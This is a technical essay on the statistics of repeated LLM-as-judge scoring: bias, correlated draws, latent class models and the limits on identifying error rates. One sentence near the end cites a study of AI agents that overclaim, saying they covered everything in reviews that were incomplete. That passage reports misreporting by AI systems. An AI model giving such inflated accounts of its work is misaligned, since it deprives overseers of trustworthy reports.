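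For one answer, let $g$ be the correct grade, $\mu$ the grader's long-run average and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single score. The grader's bias on this answer is $b = \mu - g$. The average $\bar y$ of $n$ draws misses the correct grade by

$$\bar y - g = (\bar y - \mu) + b.$$

The part in brackets is the luck of the draw. Its mean is zero and, for independent draws, its variance is $\sigma^2/n$. Squaring both sides and taking the expectation makes the cross term vanish and leaves

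$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\bar y - g)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose the long-run average is half a mark too high ($b = 0.5$) and single scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.8$. If we know $\sigma$ and the average is normally distributed, the 95% interval is $\bar y \pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$.

| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval | Root mean squared error | Chance that the interval contains the correct grade |
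|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 49% |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.51 | under 0.01% |

In every row, the interval has a 95% chance of containing the long-run average score. Its chance of containing the correct grade falls sharply with more runs, because the interval narrows around a point half a mark from that grade. Increasing the number of runs from ten to a hundred lowers the typical error only from 0.56 to 0.51. From the third run on, bias accounts for more than half of the expected squared error.

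The scores contain no information about $b$, and correcting for the grader's average severity may not remove it. If a grader is half a mark too generous on one answer and half a mark too harsh on the next, its average severity is zero, but the expected squared error on each answer is still $0.25 + \sigma^2/n$.

### Two readings of a sampled score

One way to connect the scores to the correct grade is to treat each score as a noisy measurement of it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) sets out the standard model for pass or fail verdicts. In this model, each answer either deserves a pass or doesn't. The grader passes some answers that should fail and fails some that should pass, and its repeated verdicts on an answer are independent given the correct verdict.

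If both error rates in this model are 20%, a deserving answer is four times as likely as an undeserving one to get a pass on any run. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds that the answer deserves a pass by 4, and each fail divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, four passes and one fail give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. Forty passes and ten fails, the same proportion, give odds of more than a billion billion to 1.

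The independence assumption causes that absurd certainty. It requires every deserving answer to have a pass rate of exactly 0.8 and every undeserving one a pass rate of exactly 0.2, which rules out a fluent wrong answer that the grader passes four times in five. Zhang and Martinez found that the assumption failed for all seven models they tested, and they proposed a model of the true label that allows for correlated draws.

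The alternative is to treat the whole score distribution as representing the model's own belief, so that a pass rate of 0.8 means the model assigns an 80% probability to the answer deserving a pass. Four passes in five and forty in fifty both estimate that probability, but the second estimate is more precise. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 80% likely and answers each caller at random, saying "rain" 80% of the time and "dry" otherwise. A thousand callers who pooled their answers could estimate the forecaster's probability accurately, but they would know no more about the weather than the forecaster does.

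Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, develop this reading with decision theory. They treat the model's output distribution as a subjective belief about the correct response, choose the response with the lowest expected loss, and use that expected loss as the measure of uncertainty. If the loss is squared error in marks, the best grade to report is the mean score, and the uncertainty is the variance of a single score.

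The two readings therefore give very different uncertainties for the same scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error for the correct grade on the measurement reading is 0.25 after ten runs and 0.08 after a hundred, assuming no bias. On the belief reading, the uncertainty about the correct grade is 0.8 in both cases, apart from any error in estimating the score distribution.

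### Why further draws stop helping

Once someone knows the score distribution, further draws carry no information about the correct grade. The grader's input contains the question, the rubric and the answer, but not the correct grade. With the score distribution $\theta$ fixed, the next score $y$ therefore depends only on $\theta$ and chance, so $p(y \mid \theta, g) = p(y \mid \theta)$. Bayes' rule then gives

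$$p(g \mid \theta, y) = \frac{p(g \mid \theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, g)}{p(y \mid \theta)} = p(g \mid \theta).$$

If a judge outputs its score directly, anyone who can read the token probabilities can produce a million more scores with a random number generator. Kher and colleagues simulated runs of their two helpfulness judges this way. The simulated scores were useful for testing a statistical method, but they added no information about how helpful the responses were. A grader's written reasons, by contrast, may point to a mistake that a teacher can check in the answer itself.

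When $\theta$ is unknown, draws are informative about the correct grade only through what they reveal about $\theta$:

$$p(g \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) = \int p(g \mid \theta)\;p(\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\,d\theta.$$

The second factor is the posterior for the score distribution. The first is the missing assumption, a rule for how likely each correct grade is given the score distribution. Under the measurement reading's rule, $\theta$ determines whether an answer deserves a pass, because deserving and undeserving answers have different pass rates. The belief reading sets the probability that an answer deserves a pass equal to $\theta$. Human grades might support a third rule. Suppose teachers would pass 70% of the answers that have a pass rate of 0.8 from the grader. If that pass rate is all we know about an answer, its probability of deserving a pass converges to 70% as we add runs.

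### Tests of whether model outputs are Bayesian

The belief reading would have a firmer basis if LLMs in effect carried out Bayesian inference, as several theories propose. To predict text well, a model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. A Bayesian model would keep a posterior over the possible kinds and average its predictions over that posterior, so a single output would be a draw from the resulting predictive distribution. Much of this research concerns in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, as a grader does when the prompt includes graded sample answers.

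Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested the idea on biased coins, for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian prediction. Every model began with a bias towards heads. Models without instruction training generally gave heads a probability of 60–80%, even when the prompt stated a different figure. When the prompt included example flips, the models updated their predictions broadly as Bayes' rule requires, but gave extra weight to recent flips. Most of the remaining deviation came from the models' poor priors.

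Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a stricter test. If the order of the data is irrelevant, a Bayesian's predictions must have the martingale property, which means that generating imaginary data from those predictions does not, on average, change them. In their example, an LLM is given results for 50 patients in a drug trial and generates results for the other 50. Its prediction for patient 100, averaged over the results it might generate for patients 51 to 99, should equal its prediction for patient 51, because it has received no new real data.

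Falck and colleagues asked models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue a sequence of 50 coin flips. Most models came close to satisfying the martingale property over the next 25 flips, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 flips. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main test. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

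Later replies accept the violations but dispute how much they matter. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that reordering the examples changes a model's predictions, which rules out an exact Bayesian posterior. They compared models with the Bayesian answer using log loss, the penalty for giving low probability to what happens next. With 256 coin flips in the prompt, the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction higher than that of the Bayesian answer. For scale, predicting a fair coin flip gives a log loss of 1 bit.

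*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question many times in sequence, with its earlier answers in its context. Its answer probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Answering this way also lowered accuracy on a set of commonsense questions to 50%, from 78% when the model answered directly. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt restored it to 78%. Ten scores from a single chat are therefore a different kind of data from ten scores from separate calls, which the models of the previous section assume.

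None of these experiments involved grading, and they used models that are now small or old. Even a perfect result wouldn't establish the correct grade, because a coherent Bayesian with a bad prior can be confidently wrong. When Kim and colleagues compared the seeded sequences with direct answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.13 on one benchmark but rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on another. Wang and Holmes don't require the model to be Bayesian, and they treat calibration as a separate question that has to be answered by comparison with correct responses.

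In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for question answering. They sampled several answers to each question at temperature 1 and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to training. If a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability to other answers would improve its predictions, so training should remove the gap. The correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing.

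Reasoning before answering and instruction training by reinforcement learning each broke the calibration, and LLM graders commonly have both. This is a serious problem for the belief reading because it removes the main reason to expect a pass rate of 80% to mean an 80% chance of deserving a pass. Temperature is another problem, because changing it moves the pass rate without changing the grader's information about the answer. At most one of the resulting pass rates can be the grader's belief. The belief reading is still the better guide to what extra runs can achieve, but its probabilities need checking against human grades.

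### Ambiguity and ignorance

Suppose a rubric gives 3 marks for a "complete explanation" and 1 mark for an incomplete one. An answer states every step but doesn't justify them. A grader that reads "complete" as "all steps present" gives it 3, and one that reads it as "all steps justified" gives it 1. If an LLM grader uses each reading in half its runs, the scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose the rubric is clear but the grader can't tell whether a step in a proof is valid. If it treats the step as valid and gives 3 in half its runs, and gives 1 in the other half, the scores have the same distribution.

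Statisticians call uncertainty from the item or the task aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model that knows the answer may still give varied valid responses because the question is ambiguous. Writing $r$ for the reading of the rubric that a run adopts, the variance of a single score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid r)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[y \mid r]\big).$$

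In the first example, all the variance is in the second term, and in the other example, it is all in the first term. A list of scores gives only the total variance. The remedies differ because a clearer rubric would remove the disagreement in the first example but not in the second.

Running the grader separately with each reading spelled out can help distinguish the cases. If the scores agree within each reading but differ between them, the rubric is the likely cause. However, the scores may also differ because the grader knows enough to apply one reading but not the other. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) criticises methods that infer ambiguity from how answers change across versions of a question, because the answers also depend on the model's knowledge. It estimates ambiguity from the possible interpretations instead.

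The mixture causes practical problems. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, cites earlier evidence that uncertainty measures such as agreement among repeated answers perform much worse on ambiguous questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every model, uncertainty measure and dataset tested.

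Falck and colleagues identify a related limit on independent draws. Suppose a grader passes an answer on half its runs. This split might reflect a confident prediction that half of all qualified graders would pass the answer, or a prediction that they would all agree, with pass and fail equally likely. Separate runs split evenly in both cases. Sequential draws can in principle distinguish them. If the model were told that one qualified grader had passed the answer, its probability that the next would pass it should stay at 50% in the first case and rise to 100% in the second. In practice, this works only if the model updates coherently, which the martingale tests give some reason to doubt.

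*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) makes the same distinction for LLM judges. Averaging repeated calls treats all variation as noise, but some of it may correspond to real disagreement among experts. Lail uses a regression on human labels to separate expert disagreement from the judge's ignorance. The judge's stated confidence was not an adequate substitute for this regression. GPT-5.6 Terra reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when asked to predict the rolls of three-sided dice with no information about their bias.

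The score distribution can be narrow even when the rubric is ambiguous or the grader doesn't understand the answer. A grader will score consistently if it always reads an ambiguous rubric the same way or makes the same mistake.

### When more than one grade is reasonable

The bias $b$ is the distance from a single correct grade, but some answers may not have one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a rater may find more than one rating correct. Most rating tasks still force a single choice. If a teacher and an LLM both consider 2 and 3 reasonable, and the teacher picks 3 and the LLM picks 2, the comparison records an error of one mark although they don't really disagree.

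Collecting more forced choices from people doesn't solve this. If half of a group of teachers pass an answer, the group may be split between teachers who are sure it passes and teachers who are sure it fails, or all of them may find either verdict defensible and pick one at random. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that even with error-free raters, forced choices can't in general show which ratings people found reasonable unless every combination of acceptable ratings has its own option, such as a "maybe" for raters who accept both yes and no.

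The alternative is to ask raters for every rating they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected using the usual forced-choice comparison performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using these sets of ratings.

A study of the Thai bar examination shows what indeterminacy can look like in student assessment. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLMs graded the same 15 essay answers out of 10, using the same official regulation and model answers. The examiners and LLMs agreed closely on the ten answers for which the regulation settled how to grade. The other five answered a question for which the regulation doesn't specify how to grade a candidate who reaches the right conclusion but omits the decisive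 section of the law. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 marks, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the LLMs, 22 scored in or near the higher range, three fell in between, and one came close to the lower range without consistently scoring in it.

Suppose an LLM grader's long-run average on such an answer is 7. Its bias is about zero if the two examiners who gave 7 are right, and more than five marks if the third, who gave 1.5, is right. Averaging the three grades would give a reference of 5.2, which does not match any examiner's reading of the regulation.

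An examination board could rule on the omitted section, and there would then be a single correct grade to compare with. Until it does, a more accurate report would give both grades and the reading that leads to each. An interval around 7 would not show that a qualified examiner would fail the answer.

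## Correlation between repeated scores and models of the correct grade

Any conclusion about the correct grade requires a rule that links that grade to the scores. Latent class models estimate such a rule from the scores themselves, so no one has to supply correct grades. They treat each answer's correct grade as an unobserved class and use the pattern of scores across many answers to estimate how often the grader makes each kind of error. However, the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions about repeated draws.

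### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the approach for patient records, where nobody knows the true value of an entry. In their example, which Pullin and colleagues reanalyse, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every patient's form three times, several weeks apart.

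The unknowns in the Dawid-Skene model are the share of patients who truly belong to each level and an error matrix for each rater, which gives the probability of each rating for each true level. In the Bayesian version that Pullin and colleagues fitted, the first anaesthetist has an 86% chance of rating a patient whose true level is 1 as a 1, a 10% chance of giving a 2, and a 2% chance each of giving a 3 or a 4. The original method estimates each patient's level from the current error matrices, then re-estimates the matrices from those levels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

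The model computes a patient's posterior by multiplying the share of patients at each level by the probability of every rating the patient received. The third patient had a 39% probability of level 1 and 61% of level 2. For 40 of the 45 patients, almost no uncertainty remained.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the ratings are independent once the true level is fixed. If an anaesthetist misreads a form the same way three times, the calculation treats the three ratings as independent pieces of evidence. This assumption matters far more with an LLM grader, because all the draws come from the same rater.

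### The binomial mixture

For right-or-wrong verdicts from a single grader, the Dawid-Skene model has only three unknowns. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are right. The false acceptance rate $\varepsilon_0$ is the probability that the grader accepts (passes) a wrong answer on any one run, and the false rejection rate $\varepsilon_1$ is the probability that it rejects a right one. If draws are independent given the correct verdict, the probability of $s$ acceptances in $n$ runs is

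$$P(s) = \binom{n}{s}\Big[\pi\,(1-\varepsilon_1)^{s}\,\varepsilon_1^{\,n-s} + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_0^{\,s}\,(1-\varepsilon_0)^{n-s}\Big].$$

Suppose $\varepsilon_0 = 0.15$ and $\varepsilon_1 = 0.10$. Over ten runs, right answers get 9 acceptances on average and wrong ones get 1.5. A histogram of the counts for a large set of answers has two humps. Their positions give the error rates and their relative sizes give the share of right answers, so the model can do without an answer key.

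If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong before grading, each acceptance multiplies the odds that it is right by $0.90/0.15 = 6$. Ten acceptances out of ten give odds of $6^{10}$, or about 60 million to 1. As in the earlier example with 20% error rates, the independence assumption produces absurd certainty because it rules out a fluent mistake that the grader accepts every time.

### Adding a correlation parameter

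Zhang and Martinez let the acceptance rate vary among answers with the same correct verdict. Each right answer has its own acceptance rate from a beta distribution with mean $1-\varepsilon_1$, and each wrong answer has one from a beta distribution with mean $\varepsilon_0$:

$$\theta \mid \text{right} \sim \text{Beta}\big((1-\varepsilon_1)\kappa,\ \varepsilon_1\kappa\big), \qquad \theta \mid \text{wrong} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\varepsilon_0\kappa,\ (1-\varepsilon_0)\kappa\big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

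Draws on an answer are independent given its acceptance rate $\theta$, but not given only the correct verdict. The parameter $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two draws on the same answer among answers with the same correct verdict. At $\rho = 0$ every right answer has the same acceptance rate, as in the binomial mixture. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the grader gives each answer the same verdict on every run.

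The loss of information follows from a short calculation. Among answers with the same correct verdict, let $p$ be the average acceptance rate. The variance of $\theta$ is then $\rho\,p(1-p)$, and the scatter of $n$ draws around $\theta$ adds $(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)/n$. Together they give the variance of the observed share of acceptances:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from surveys that sample people in clusters such as households. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective number of draws, the number of independent draws that would estimate $p$ equally well:

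$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, the effective number of independent draws approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.8, ten draws are equivalent to 1.22 independent ones, and adding more draws can never raise this above 1.25.

### Ten acceptances out of ten

With the beta-binomial model, the first acceptance still multiplies the odds by 6. Later ones do less, because a grader that has accepted an answer once will probably accept it again whether or not it is right. With $\rho = 0.8$, the second acceptance multiplies the odds by 1.18 and the tenth by only 1.02. The product of all ten is

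$$\prod_{j=0}^{9}\frac{0.90\,\kappa + j}{0.15\,\kappa + j} = \prod_{j=0}^{9}\frac{0.225+j}{0.0375+j} \approx 9.9.$$

The nine extra runs therefore raise the probability that the answer is right by five percentage points, from 0.86 after a single acceptance to 0.91.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective number of draws | Odds after ten acceptances | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
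| 0 | 10 | 60 million to 1 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 284 to 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 33 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.9 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 7.5 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |

A hundred acceptances out of a hundred draws at $\rho = 0.8$ would give odds of about 15 to 1. The odds can rise slowly even though the effective number of draws has a ceiling, because that number measures how precisely the draws estimate an average rate. The strength of evidence from an unbroken run of acceptances depends on the shape of the beta curves near 1, which nobody has checked closely for LLM graders.

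A single rejection changes the estimate more than the nine extra acceptances did. If the grader accepts the answer nine times and rejects it once, the binomial mixture gives odds of 1.2 million to 1 that the answer is right. The beta-binomial model with $\rho = 0.8$ gives 1.1 to 1, a probability of 53%. Five acceptances in ten give 41%, and one gives 30%. With a correlation this high, most answers get ten identical verdicts, and only a few get a split. About 10% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones would produce a split, so a split is only weak evidence about whether the answer is right.

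### The correlation in seven open models

Zhang and Martinez measured $\rho$ on VerifyBench, a benchmark in which each item has a question, a reference answer, a model's response, and a human label for whether the response matches the reference. At least two people labelled each response, and a third settled disagreements. The judge has to make the same decision as the labellers. String matching isn't enough because the same quantity can be written in different algebraic forms.

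The experiment used 150 items from the main, balanced set, where about half the responses are correct, and 100 from a harder set, where 24% of the sampled responses are correct. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged every item ten times at temperature 0.7 under each of three prompts: the benchmark's own, the same prompt with a request to rate the item's difficulty, and one that left out the reference answer. This produced 52,500 judgments in 42 settings, each a combination of model, prompt and set.

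The correlation has to be estimated among answers with the same human label. A perfect grader accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, so its draws look perfectly correlated when all answers are pooled, even though it makes no errors. Zhang and Martinez therefore separated right answers from wrong ones, compared the variance of the acceptance share in each group with its value under independence, and combined the results. On the balanced set, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 over the 21 settings, and ten draws were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The figures for the benchmark's own prompt follow.

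| Judge | Total error rate $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1$ | Correlation $\rho$ | Ten draws are worth | Ceiling $1/\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-1b-it | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.11 | 0.81 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 0.09 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
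| Qwen3-32B | 0.13 | 0.72 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

The correlation has no clear relation to the judge's size or accuracy, and the weakest and most accurate judges have nearly the same value. Over all 42 settings, including the harder set, the ceiling ranged from 1.04 to 3.13 draws. Treating ten draws as independent would typically give a standard error 2.7 times too small.

The extra variance could arise because some items are harder than others. The judges' own difficulty ratings accounted for only 0% to 35% of it, and for under 15% in four of the six models that allowed the comparison. One model rated all 250 items as 1 or 2 out of 5.

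Ten different models provide more evidence than ten draws from one model, but much less than ten independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same design-effect formula to the errors of nine judges from seven model families and found that they were worth about two independent votes. These studies used other benchmarks, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for repeated draws. Different models also share errors to different degrees, so *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) represents the dependence between judges explicitly. A single correlation can describe draws from one grader because those draws are interchangeable.

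### Intervals from the two models

Zhang and Martinez fitted both models to each of the 42 settings without the human labels, then checked the estimates against values computed from the labels. This table gives the share of settings in which a 95% credible interval contained the labelled value.

| Model and set | Share of right answers | False acceptance | False rejection | Average width for false acceptance |
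|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, balanced | 62% | 0% | 24% | 0.04 |
| Binomial, harder | 52% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Beta-binomial, balanced | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0.53 |
| Beta-binomial, harder | 90% | 57% | 67% | 0.38 |

In all 42 settings, the binomial intervals for false acceptance missed the true rate and the binomial model underestimated the total error rate, the latter by a median of 0.31. This happens because correlated scores make the acceptance counts cluster at 0 and 10, and a binomial model can fit this only by setting both error rates close to zero and treating the wrongly accepted answers as right. With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.15$, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.8$, about 85% of right answers get ten acceptances, compared with 35% if the draws were independent. Ten acceptances also occur for 9% of wrong answers, which would be practically impossible under independence.

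The beta-binomial intervals have much better coverage than the binomial ones, but they are wide. An interval 0.5 wide might run from 10% to 60%. For a teacher who wants to know how often the grader accepts wrong answers, the main lesson is that unlabelled scores can't give a precise answer. The beta-binomial point estimates were also closer than the binomial ones, with a median error of 0.13 in the total error rate.

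### What the counts can identify

A parameter is identifiable if no other value would produce the same distribution of data. Otherwise, even an unlimited number of answers couldn't determine it. The binomial mixture needs at least three draws per answer for its parameters to be identifiable. Zhang and Martinez prove that adding an unknown correlation raises this to five for almost every parameter value, and that four draws are not always enough.

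They give two cases that are indistinguishable with four draws. In the first, half the answers are right, false acceptance is 15%, false rejection is 10% and $\rho$ is 0.5. In the second, a quarter of the answers are right, false acceptance is 38%, false rejection is 5% and $\rho$ is 0.71. Both produce exactly the same proportions of answers with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 acceptances, but the proportions differ with a fifth draw.

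More draws can't resolve another ambiguity. Suppose 30% of answers are right, with false acceptance at 15% and false rejection at 10%. The counts would be identical if 70% were right and the grader accepted 90% of wrong answers and rejected 85% of right ones. The humps are in the same places, but the labels "right" and "wrong" have changed sides. To choose between the two cases, the model assumes that the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones:

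$$J = (1-\varepsilon_1) - \varepsilon_0 > 0.$$

This difference is Youden's $J$, a measure from medical testing that equals 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. The assumption failed in seven of the 42 settings, all on the harder set with the prompt that left out the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself. Those seven settings account for every missed beta-binomial interval for false rejection and seven of the nine missed intervals for false acceptance on that set. Without them, coverage on that set is 86% for false acceptance and 100% for false rejection.

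As the correlation approaches 1, identification fails in a third way, because each answer gets either all acceptances or none and the data give only the overall share accepted. A share of 52.5% could mean that 52.5% of the answers are right and the grader is perfect, or that half are right and the grader accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of beta curves. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) considers LLM raters whose errors may depend on one another in any way, since models share training data and methods. The Dawid-Skene method then can't determine the error rates, and the data can only narrow them to a range. The beta-binomial model gets a definite answer by restricting the dependence to one parameter and a particular family of curves. If right answers include a cluster that the grader always rejects, for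 instance because they use an unusual method, that restriction may be wrong, and the unlabelled counts may not reveal it.

### Simulations with a known truth

Zhang and Martinez simulated 250 answers at a time from the beta-binomial model itself to separate these problems from doubts about human labels. They set the share of right answers to 30% and used the error rates from the worked item. The results for ten draws per answer show how both models perform as the correlation rises. Coverage is for the total error rate, whose true value is 0.25.

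| Correlation $\rho$ | Coverage, binomial | Coverage, beta-binomial | Accuracy of a single verdict | Accuracy of a majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 95% | 86% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 88% | 86% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 56% | 86% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 36% | 86% | 86% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the beta-binomial model estimated the total error rate at about 0.06 on average, a quarter of its true value. The simulated data matched the model's assumptions exactly, so the underestimate comes from the lack of information in the counts. Twenty draws per answer were no better than ten. Majority voting is nearly perfect with independent draws, but at this correlation it is no more accurate than a single verdict.

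These coverage rates look worse than those on the balanced benchmark set, although most of the correlations there were high too. For speed, the simulations used maximum likelihood and approximate intervals, while the experiment used full Bayesian posteriors with a prior on $\rho$. The Bayesian intervals were wide enough to include the truth more often, which is a reason to prefer them, but wider intervals don't supply information missing from the draws.

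### Why labels on other answers don't settle this one

The size of $J$ determines how well the posterior separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and Martinez measured this separation by the AUROC of the posterior probability that an answer is right.

| Youden's $J$ | Settings | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.85 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 |

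The first row falls below chance because it includes the seven settings where $J$ is negative or zero and the model ranks answers in reverse. Apart from these reversals, when every answer has the same number of draws, the beta-binomial model ranks answers in the same order as a plain count of acceptances, so its advantage is in the probabilities it attaches to the counts.

When $J$ is small, any count of acceptances is weak evidence. If the grader accepts 65% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, one acceptance raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to only 59%. Ten acceptances out of ten at a correlation of 0.5 raise it to 69%, compared with 97% for the more accurate grader in the worked item.

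Human labels on a sample of answers show which class is which, so the model no longer has to assume that $J$ is positive, and two draws per answer are then enough for identification. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the labels of 10% of the items, the average error in the estimated share of right answers fell from 0.122 to 0.027 in the settings with a positive $J$, and from 0.273 to 0.040 in the others. They chose the labelled items so that right and wrong ones appeared in the correct proportions, which is impossible in practice, so real gains would be somewhat smaller.

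The ranking of the other answers did not improve. With a positive $J$, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.75, because a few labels sometimes led the model to infer the wrong class as the one the grader accepts more often. A separate simulation with randomly chosen labels showed the same pattern. At $J = 0.20$, labelling 50 of 500 answers cut the typical error in the overall share from 0.32 to 0.06, while the AUROC stayed near 0.65. The 50 labels estimated the overall share equally well without any LLM scores.

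Labels on other answers only help estimate the quantities that all answers share, namely $\pi$, $\varepsilon_0$, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\rho$. The only evidence specific to an answer is its own count of acceptances. However many other answers are labelled, two answers with seven acceptances in ten get the same probability of being correct, even if one is right and the other wrong. Labels can make that shared probability accurate, which is the purpose of recalibration with human grades. They can also show that a grader with $J$ near 0 is a poor one. For a grader with $J = -0.30$, correcting the direction with labels raised the AUROC from 0.27 to 0.72.

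### Newer graders

Zhang and Martinez do not claim that their numbers apply to proprietary models. Their experiment covers one task, matching an answer to a reference, with yes-or-no verdicts and small open models, most of them run without extended reasoning. They collected only ten draws per item, so they extrapolated the ceilings using a formula. They also found some human labels that were hard to defend. These could account for part of the measured correlation, because when a label is wrong, a grader that repeatedly gives the correct verdict is counted as wrong every time.

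Studies of newer graders have measured consistency in other ways. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 incomplete reviews by AI agents eight times, deciding whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or claimed to have covered everything. All eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the reviews. Most of the splits were between not mentioning the gap and claiming full coverage, which people might also find hard to tell apart. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had five OpenAI models find the faulty step in the same 20 agent runs, three times each. The most consistent model repeated its answer exactly in 19 runs and the least consistent in 5, and the GPT-6 models were generally more consistent than GPT-5.5 and o3. In *CARE* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded sentences five times with a three-level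 rubric for medical and scientific summaries. All five scores matched for 63% to 90% of sentences, depending on the dataset and task.

None of these figures is the correlation in the design effect, because they describe all answers together. To convert one into the other, let $d$ be the probability that two draws on the same answer disagree, among answers with the same correct verdict, and let $e$ be the grader's error rate on those answers. Then

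$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2e(1-e)}.$$

Suppose two draws disagree on 4% of such answers. If the grader is wrong 15% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.84, and any number of draws is equivalent to at most 1.2 independent ones. If it is wrong only 2.5% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.18 and the limit is 5.6. Most errors in the first case are the same on every run, while most in the second are one-off errors that voting can remove. As graders improve, $\rho$ could rise or fall, depending on whether training removes the repeated errors faster than the random ones, which can't be determined from consistency figures alone.

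The term "intraclass correlation" adds to the confusion because it usually refers to a measure of reliability, where a high value is good. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each and reported a correlation of 0.75 for single scores and 0.94 for the average of five. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports 0.98 for Claude Haiku 4.5 over three runs at temperature 0. These correlations include real differences in quality between the answers. They measure how closely the scores match the grader's own long-run average, and that match does improve steadily with more runs.

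The same distinction applies to advice on how many runs to use. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, a majority vote of 11 runs was enough to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Eleven runs may therefore be a sensible number for finding which response the judge usually picks, but they may still provide less information than two independent judgments about which response is better.

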